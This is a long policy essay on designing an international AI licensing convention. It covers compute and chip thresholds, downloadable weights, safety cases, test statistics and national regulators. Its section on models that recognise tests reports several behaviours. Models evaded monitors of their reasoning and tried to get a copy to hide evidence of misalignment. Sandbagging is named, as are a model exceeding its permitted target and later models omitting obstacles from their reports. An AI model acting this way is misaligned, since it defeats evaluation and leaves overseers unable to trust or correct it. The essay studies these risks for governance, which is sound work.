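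Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a level below the frontier to leave room for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The choice is defensible if the aim is to halt development. But in a licensing scheme, where models above the threshold need a certificate but remain legal, 10²⁴ FLOP would cover many models that are no longer remarkable. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

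The chip limit determines how long a cheater would need to exceed the compute limit. In the earlier example, 1,000 chips reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years at the same rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each (about 40 percent of an H100's top speed). Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and slightly better use of the chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could train GPT-4 about 23 times a month. At that rate, the site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half.

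Under the 1,000-chip threshold that Trager and colleagues gave as an example, an owner with 990 chips could train a covered model in a month without needing a licence for the data centre. A limit of 16 chips would close most of this loophole, but many more owners would have to register. The lower limit would still affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### How a fixed limit ages

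Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP in three years, so the compute limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to still cover it.

Scher and colleagues cite a faster historical rate, a threefold saving each year, which would lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. The chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. The agency would then have to monitor individual chips and, before long, home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. For this reason, their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Sudden advances are also a problem. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by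 a factor of about seven. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as limits fall, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

Regulators with small staffs have the opposite problem, because a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers' budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A national body that had to examine each model in depth would want to raise the threshold so it could concentrate on the newest ones.

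Whether to raise or lower the limit depends on which danger regulators are mainly worried about. If it is the unknown abilities of the next model, they can raise the limit once the previous generation has proved harmless. If it is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they have to lower the limit, because models with that ability get cheaper to train every year. To address both dangers, a convention could set a low limit for reporting, which costs a developer little, and require a full certificate only when a model is larger than any examined before or early tests find a dangerous ability.

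### Improvement after training

A model can become much more capable after its main training run. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, by training its existing V3 model further. Scholefield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this further training. Leaving it out would give developers a reason to move compute from the main run into post-training.

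Scher and colleagues limit post-training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, about 1 percent of the compute behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the limit applies to each run separately, a developer could legally post-train one model in ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of 9 × 10²³. The limit should therefore apply to the total training a model has had, including training by other companies.

Adding up the training compute behind a model is harder with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model may need little compute of its own, but it benefits from everything that went into the large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around compute thresholds that no existing regime can independently check for. A convention could at least require developers to declare which models theirs learned from,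 and treat a model distilled from a certified one as a new version of the certified model.

### Heavy computation at the time of use

Developers can also use more compute on each answer without changing the weights. The model may reason for longer, or produce many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it makes many attempts. A licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss the second model. Ansari finds that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and British plans do not cover computation at the time of use.

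This gap is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

A limit on the compute used for each answer would be hard to enforce, and checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy. Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring and controlling use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but none is adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft focuses on training, and say that controlling use would require more invasive measures.

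For models that already exist, it makes more sense to certify the model together with its conditions of use. The certificate would state which tools the model may use and the most computation it may spend on a task, and the company would need a new examination to exceed these limits. This can work for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it fails once anyone can download the weights.

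### Downloadable weights

The Decoder reports that DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights under the MIT licence, so anyone may copy and change the model. A national body can order a company to stop offering a model online, but it cannot recall copies from thousands of computers. Ansari notes that controls on the platform that runs a model may survive fine-tuning even when the model's own safeguards do not. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, and they intend their post-training limit to prevent large modifications instead.

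The national body therefore has to decide before the weights are released. A convention could require a separate certificate for publication, so that a company might be allowed to offer a model through its servers but not to publish the weights. The publication certificate could apply at a lower compute level, since a mistake would be permanent. But universities, small companies and countries without their own frontier developers rely on downloadable models, and restricting publication would make them depend more on a few foreign firms.

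The rule would also achieve little if it bound only the countries with the best closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap between the best open-weight models and the closed frontier at four months. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months, and the strongest open model was from the Chinese company Z.ai. If China stayed outside the convention, other states might restrict a capability at home and still see an open model with that capability released abroad within a year.

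### Military systems

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme, which makes the scheme easier for states to accept. Miotti's draft covers "civilian or military" systems. Scher and colleagues apply their limits to training by governments as well as by companies.

An exemption for armed forces is easy to abuse because civilian and military AI use the same chips and methods. A government could move a prohibited project into its defence ministry, or give a company a military contract, and the agency would have no right to ask about it. Rival states would suspect this even if it never happened. But without an exemption, states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret sites, and the most powerful states might refuse to join.

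An arms control treaty can reduce the conflict by limiting the size of a military activity without revealing its purpose. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. An AI convention could likewise require states to declare their military clusters and keep every run below the limit, while inspectors would see as little of the data and results as possible. The earlier version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It allows some of this flexibility by letting the agency adapt its checks to a site's importance for national security.

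A convention that covered military systems would still not be a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a drone may take so little compute to train that it would fall below all of these limits. States that want to restrict such weapons would need a rule based on how a system is used.

### Who should be able to change a threshold

Limits become outdated, so someone must be able to change them faster than states can amend a treaty. Miotti's draft makes the agency responsible for adjusting the limits and requires the parties to review them at least once a year. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the agency's head can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change. In the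 version on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of a fifteen-member council can keep the change in place.

The veto may be necessary to get the two countries to join, but it also lets a country loosen the rules by blocking every reduction, because a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. A better arrangement would let a reduction stand unless the council voted to reverse it, and require broad agreement for an increase. The EU's experience suggests that the power to update a limit is not enough to ensure that updates happen. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update its 2023 threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A fixed review date and a duty to publish reasons for leaving the limit unchanged would make such delay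 harder.

Raising the limit should also require different evidence from lowering it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that an agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, but raise it only with something like a provable guarantee of safety. To justify lowering it, the agency could show that models just below the limit had gained a dangerous capability, or that developers could now reach a known capability with much less compute. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would let the agency gather such evidence by testing models trained within the limits. A period without accidents is not enough to justify raising the limit, because the models that have caused no harm are smaller than those a higher limit would permit.

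## Setting the safety standard and testing against it

What a developer has to prove depends on what the certificate would state. The public would like an assurance that a model is safe, but nobody can honestly give one yet. A narrower certificate might state that version 4.1 of a model, running behind its developer's filters, gave untrained volunteers no significant help in planning a nerve-agent attack during tests in March. An examiner can check that claim, but it doesn't cover what the model would do without the filters or what version 4.2 will do. A safety standard therefore has to specify which claims a developer must support, how strong the evidence must be and how long the finding remains valid.

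### The model, the developer and the safeguards

A certificate can cover the model's behaviour, the developer's processes, or the safeguards around the system that customers use. Behaviour includes what a model can do and what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Processes include how the developer protects the model's weights and who can stop a launch. Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and access rules that limit the damage if the model misbehaves or a customer tries to misuse it.

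A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers did not run on some 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a thorough test of the classifiers would not have exposed this. An auditor might have found it in an afternoon by comparing the company's traffic with its classifier logs.

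Of the three, processes are the most familiar to regulators. Scholefield and colleagues point to the IAEA's reviews of safety culture, which assess whether an organisation really gives priority to safety. Reviewers visit a nuclear site, read its procedures and interview staff about how they understand the risks. An AI company could pass such a review and still train a dangerous model, because good procedures cannot make up for a gap in the science.

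### Capability tests, safety cases and audits

A capability test scores a model on a set of tasks. Luca Righetti argues, in an essay that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, that failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A model that cannot answer hard questions about pathogens is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon from one, but a model that answers them correctly may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti would therefore first decide what result would persuade a sceptical minister to halt development, then design a test that could produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon.

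A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Small changes to the wording of a question can significantly change a model's performance, so a developer that wants a low score has an incentive not to look for the wording that works best. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

In a safety case, the developer must identify the hazards, describe how each could lead to harm, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is below a set limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses much the same form to assess misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The assessment rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that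 safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about.

Because the claims are numbered, a reviewer can challenge one and see which others depend on it. Some claims, however, are harder to test than others. Experiments can measure how often a monitor catches a planted attack, but they cannot establish the seventh claim, that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

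The value of an outside audit depends on how much access the auditors have to the model. Auditors with black-box access use the model as a customer would, while those with white-box access can also examine its weights and train it further, for instance to draw out its full ability at a task it had been failing. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to leave routine benchmark tests to private auditors and reserve deeper examinations for public officials with security clearances. This would protect trade secrets, but governments would need to employ people able to carry out those examinations.

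### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues combine these methods in their own proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would apply to any model above a compute threshold, which the national AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would examine a model during development, at intervals the institutes approved, and with some access to its internal workings. They could also demand a safety case showing that risks stayed below stated numerical levels. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's information security, risk management and safety culture. An international laboratory like MAGIC would not be exempt.

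The institutes must be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. If they determine that it does, the state parties must make sure its development pauses.

Those two rules don't cover cases where an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but has not determined that it is dangerous, which will be common with today's tests. The proposal does not settle whether development continues in the meantime. Drafters could make the treaty stricter by requiring a pause after inconclusive results too, or make developers' home governments more likely to sign by letting work continue for a few weeks under closer supervision while the institute runs more tests. The treaty also needs to define "unacceptable", or each rival country's institute will use its own definition.

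### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that every trial of a model has the same probability p of ending in a dangerous failure, and that the trials are independent of one another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

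After 300 trials without a failure, an examiner can state with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent. To claim a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the examiner needs three million trials without a failure.

These bounds are weak for a product with many users. If a service handles 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 percent means a million failures a day, and a rate of one in a million still means a hundred. Stronger bounds quickly become impractical to establish by testing. If each trial takes an AI agent an hour, three million trials take 125 days with a thousand copies running day and night.

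Nuclear regulators also have to show that accidents are rare enough, but they don't have to rely on operating experience alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, is that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Showing this from experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Engineers instead measure how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and calculate how often those failures would combine to cause an accident. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, so an AI examiner has to rely on trials of the whole system, which are poor evidence about rare events.

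The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials were ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and the model always reacts the same way to a given scenario. The examiner then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 10 percent.

Differences between testing and use weaken the result further. Customers connect models to tools, files and other agents that testers didn't anticipate. If 2 percent of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the trials provide no evidence about that 2 percent, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 1 percent to almost 3 percent. Attackers are a greater danger than chance failures, because they search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards and then reuse it. A low failure rate in ordinary trials doesn't show how long that search would take.

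### Models that recognise a test

The calculation is unreliable if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the n tests, only the other n(1 − r) show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real, so the bound on its failure rate in those situations becomes 3/(n(1 − r)). If the model recognises 90 percent of 300 tests, the bound rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. The examiner does not know r, and the model's output may not reveal which tests it recognised.

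Some models have said when they suspected a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer honesty about what was happening. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) recorded more signs that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, knew when it was under evaluation. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The second finding makes the first more serious, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has recognised a test.

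They also make good results hard to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48 percent of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It asked readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness.

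The fall from 48 percent to zero could mean that OpenAI fixed the behaviour, or that Astra had learned what such tests look like. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had already written in its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's own incident reports described attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

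Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This makes test conditions more like real use, at least for coding. It helps less with the rare situations that matter most, such as a model's first real chance to copy its own weights, because testers have no ordinary traffic from which to build those tests.

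### What outside reviewers found in 2026

In August Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In October three METR researchers assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A certificate based on this review would therefore rest mostly on the models' limited capabilities, and would lose that basis as soon as a more capable model arrived.

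The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that had read only the published report would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

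METR had much better access for its next assessment, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative from the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster.

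That worry is reasonable on commercial grounds and, for anyone who fears a race, on safety grounds too. But it is a serious obstacle to an international certificate, because other states would have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence for it. An inspector with the legal right to see everything and a duty to keep it secret would solve only part of the problem, because foreign governments would still have to trust the inspector.

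Some companies are voluntarily giving outside evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. It also reports that Anthropic can no longer veto the publication of their risk analysis.

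Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. On 29 November its two directors told the prime minister that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe, according to the passages quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

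Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concludes that talk of auditing is premature. Auditors check claims against a standard, and AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can work out standards in the open.

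The objection is right about loss of control, but it applies less to some other things a certificate might cover. Auditors already know how to check whether a company protects its servers or runs its filters on all its traffic. Testers can often show that a weak model cannot do a particular dangerous task. But nobody can currently certify that a highly capable model will not act against the people in charge of it. If a convention required that finding for every model, the agency would have to refuse to certify all the most capable ones or accept assurances it could not check.

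### Certificates for a limited use and a limited time

Supporters of certification can answer that regulators in other fields also approve things they do not fully understand. Under the 3/n rule used in medicine, if none of the 3,000 patients in a drug's trials suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million users. Regulators approve such drugs and require manufacturers to report harm afterwards. When patients urgently need a medicine, the European Union can also authorise it conditionally before the data are complete. The authorisation lasts a year, and the company must keep supplying the missing data to renew it.

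An AI certificate could work the same way. The national body might first allow a model to serve a few thousand vetted customers, without access to the open internet, and permit wider use after some months without serious incidents. Each stage would produce evidence from real use, which laboratory tests lack. The certificate would expire on a fixed date, and the national body could suspend it at any time.

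Aviation shows the value and the limits of revocation. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, in March 2019, and the American ban lasted twenty months. But the two crashes had already killed 346 people. Revocation limits the harm from a product that fails visibly and a little at a time. It is much less useful when the first failure is catastrophic, and it comes too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

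The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a drug cannot behave better during its trial, while a model could behave well until it had passed every stage. Staged approval that begins with the first customers may also start too late, since Anthropic's own safety argument considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely inside the company than in outside use. The first stage should therefore be permission for the developer's own staff to use the model, with limits on what it may do to the company's code and computers.

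### Renewal after an update

Developers replace their models faster than most schemes could certify them. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 7 October it published another, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two smaller models. It published the card for GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, on 17 November, 75 days after Astra's. No one could have finished the 125-day test programme described above in that time.

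Evidence about one version of an AI model may not hold for the next. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An examiner who retested only the behaviour OpenAI set out to improve would have missed this change for the worse.

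The certificate would need to state the conditions of use, identify the exact weights by a digital fingerprint, and list the filters. The developer would have to notify the national body of any change to the weights or filters. If the developer had replaced only a filter, examiners would attack the new filter and check that it ran on all traffic. If the weights had changed, examiners would repeat the whole set of behavioural tests and add scenarios the developer had never seen.

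The developer would also go through its safety case and mark each claim that the update affected. Suppose the original case relied on the claim that the model could not hack well enough to disable its monitors. If the new version scores much higher on hacking tests, that claim fails, and the developer needs another argument before it can renew its certificate. Customers could meanwhile keep using the old version under the old certificate, unless the tests revealed a fault in both versions. Developers should be able to release an urgent security fix at once and have it examined afterward, because otherwise the rules would keep a known flaw in use.

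All this depends on developers reporting changes honestly. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program more power to push the nose down, and some of the officials assessing the aircraft did not learn of the change. That program contributed to the aircraft's two fatal crashes. A developer that conceals a change should lose its certificate even if the change turns out to be harmless.

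### Shared tests between countries

A certificate is of little use abroad unless other governments trust the tests behind it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has done the most to build that trust. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. In its first joint exercise, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises compared how models performed in several languages and, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

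The network's exercises aimed to improve testing methods rather than to pass or fail a model, and they are still a long way from a common pass mark. A convention would need those improvements before it could rely on anyone's verdict. If two institutes get different scores from the same model because one allowed it more attempts, a developer could take its model to the more lenient one.

Mutual recognition is the harder step. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. The British and American institutes showed that closer cooperation is possible when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. For states without an institute, Scholefield and colleagues mention regional institutes. China was not a founding member of the network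 and had no official national institute when their review was written, though they cite research that found five Chinese organisations together doing similar work. For American and Chinese regulators to accept the same certificate, experts from both countries would need to design at least some of the tests together.

Anyone can test a model like Llama, whose weights are public, but for closed models the institutes mostly depend on developers' goodwill. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to Britain's, often with British help, but Britain's has no legal power to make companies share models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get to test the two companies' latest models, and that Anthropic had declined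 for the second time in a month. Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to stop them. Until national law provides those powers, a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test.

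## Setting up the national body

A convention would bind states, but companies train the models, so each state party needs an office with the power to give companies orders. Only national law can let officials enter a data centre, demand test results or refuse a licence. The Council of Europe's AI convention already obliges each party to set up or designate a means of overseeing compliance that has the independence, expertise and resources it needs. That treaty lets a party use an existing regulator and does not require certification.

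Proposals for a stronger national body would have it write detailed rules, certify that a particular product or developer meets them, or both. A legislature cannot pass a new statute every time developers change how they train models, so it sets the aims and limits and delegates the rest, such as the level of a compute threshold or the list of required tests. The body should consult the public before adopting rules because they affect a whole industry. A certificate concerns one applicant, and the people deciding whether to grant it need engineering skill and access to trade secrets.

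The statute has to give the national body explicit power to set and revise the threshold at which AI counts as dangerous. US judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. If Congress told the body to control "dangerous AI" without saying who defines the term, a developer could ask a court to define it narrowly. An explicit power to set the threshold would be harder to challenge.

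### Calo's expert adviser

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *The case for a federal robotics commission* for Brookings in 2014. He began with Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. The American road safety regulator could not tell whether software was to blame, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought regulators could not keep borrowing NASA's engineers as robots became common. Legislators made mistakes too. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal the definition.

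Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would have been a small group of engineers and lawyers. It would advise the regulators of cars, drones, surgical robots and trading algorithms, fund basic research, and file briefs in court cases that turned on complex software. It would not write rules or certify products, at least at first. Calo thought a general enforcement regime would be highly undesirable so early in the technology's development.

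Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that advisory bodies tend to grow into regulators. Calo had partly conceded this by describing the commission as the beginning of an agency that might one day regulate robotics. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that he had overlooked existing efforts, including the National Robotics Initiative and the White House's coordination work. Calo did consider some existing offices, but he expected that dividing the expertise among them would make less sense as robots became more common.

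Congress never created the commission. The American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since taken on some similar work for AI models. Such an adviser would help a state party whose regulators already have legal powers but lack engineers. It could not stop a training run, so it would not be enough for a convention that limits training.

### Scherer's certifying agency

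Two years later, Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposed an American agency with both roles. A board appointed by the executive and approved by the legislature would make policy. It would define AI, set the standards for certification and write the rules for testing. The legislature would have to ratify the definition of AI, because that definition determines how far the agency's power extends. Ratification is a sensible check on an agency expanding its own power, but it would be slow if the definition included a compute threshold that needed revising every year.

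A separate staff of specialists would issue the certificates. An applicant would test its system in a closed environment, then hand over the complete source code, the test results and a description of the hardware and software it had used. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system on factors such as the risk of physical injury, whether its goals matched people's, and whether people could control it. It could limit a certificate to certain settings, and a new version of a certified system would get a quicker review. Scherer suggested that the rules might bar testing on networked computers. Today that would make it hard to test AI agents that normally work on the internet.

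Certification would be voluntary, but tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, would give companies a reason to apply. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had failed to take reasonable care. The companies behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, which means they would pay even if they had been careful. The victim could also collect the full amount from any one of them, from the designer to the operator, and that company could then seek shares from the others.

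Suppose a system causes $10 million of harm and a victim has a 30 percent chance of proving negligence. The expected liability is then

certified: 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million;
uncertified: 1 × $10 million = $10 million.

The certificate saves the company $7 million only if the accident happens. If the chance of such an accident over the product's life is 5 percent, the certificate is worth 0.05 × $7 million, or $350,000, and the company will apply if the tests, the delay and the disclosure of its code cost less than that. For a product with a 1 percent chance of the same accident, the certificate is worth only $70,000. The scheme therefore gives the makers of riskier products more reason to apply, which is what a regulator would want.

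The same discount can weaken a certified company's reasons to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of the accident from 5 percent to 2 percent. It saves an uncertified company 0.03 × $10 million, or $300,000, so the company buys it. It saves a certified company only $90,000 if the chance of proving negligence stays at 30 percent. A court might well find it negligent to leave out such a cheap safeguard, which would raise that chance, but the victim's lawyers would first have to discover that the safeguard existed. The agency should therefore require such safeguards in its standard.

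Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets can lose no more than $2 billion, whether it causes $3 billion of damage or $100 billion. Scherer proposed a public fund for victims of certified systems whose makers were all insolvent, but a fund sized for ordinary accidents could not cover a catastrophe. His agency would also have no power to ban a system, because he did not want to stifle innovation. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but the national body needs to be able to refuse permission for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

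Congress has not adopted Scherer's plan. More recent liability proposals would give victims stronger claims without tying liability to certification, as he does. Senators Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In July a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. If a state passed it in that form, Scherer's agency would have much less to offer a frontier developer.

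### The European Parliament's register of robots

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Parliament wanted an EU register of advanced robots, at least for the categories that needed one, and asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI, which might run the register. The agency would give public authorities technical, ethical and legal expertise, monitor how people used robots, and recommend rules. It would not certify robots. A company would need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state to sell throughout the Union.

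This arrangement saves a company from repeating the same tests in 27 countries, but it also lets the company choose the most lenient authority. The resolution therefore called for effective market surveillance, meaning checks on products already on sale.

The resolution also listed ways to pay victims, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Companies that contributed to the fund might get limited liability, and a robot's registration number would show which fund covered it. Scherer would instead grant limited liability for passing a safety examination. The fund would be more certain to compensate victims but would do less to prevent accidents, unless companies had to contribute more for riskier robots.

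Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123 according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), or by 451 to 138 according to the European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission could refuse to follow the resolution but had to give reasons. The EU did not create the robotics agency or adopt the resolution's most famous suggestion, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most autonomous robots. The Commission later proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, according to AI Standard of Care. The ideas of a register and Union-wide approval both reappeared in the AI Act of 2024.

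### The Russian bill and the Model Convention

In December 2016 the law firm Dentons drafted a Russian law on robotics for the investment company Grishin Robotics, according to a Dentons press release (2017). The bill was mostly about property and liability. The Lawyer Magazine's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* reported that the bill defined a class of "robot agents" that would take part in commerce, and that a robot's owner and possessor would be liable for its actions once responsibility had passed from the manufacturer. Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), in *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*, published the text and proposed passing the legislation in stages: first a national policy, then a basic law that classified robots and set rules for registering models, and finally changes to the laws for particular industries. The basic law would also state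 which robots counted as sources of increased danger, a category in Russian law that already makes car owners liable without fault.

The bill did not become law, but according to Miriam McNabb, editor of the drone news site DRONELIFE, it led to a more ambitious document. In November 2017 Victor Naumov of Dentons and Andrey Neznamov, head of the research centre Robopravo, published the Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, whose 42 articles Robotrends printed in full. The convention combines new rules with ones others had suggested, such as a "black box" that records everything a robot does and a "red button" that switches it off at once.

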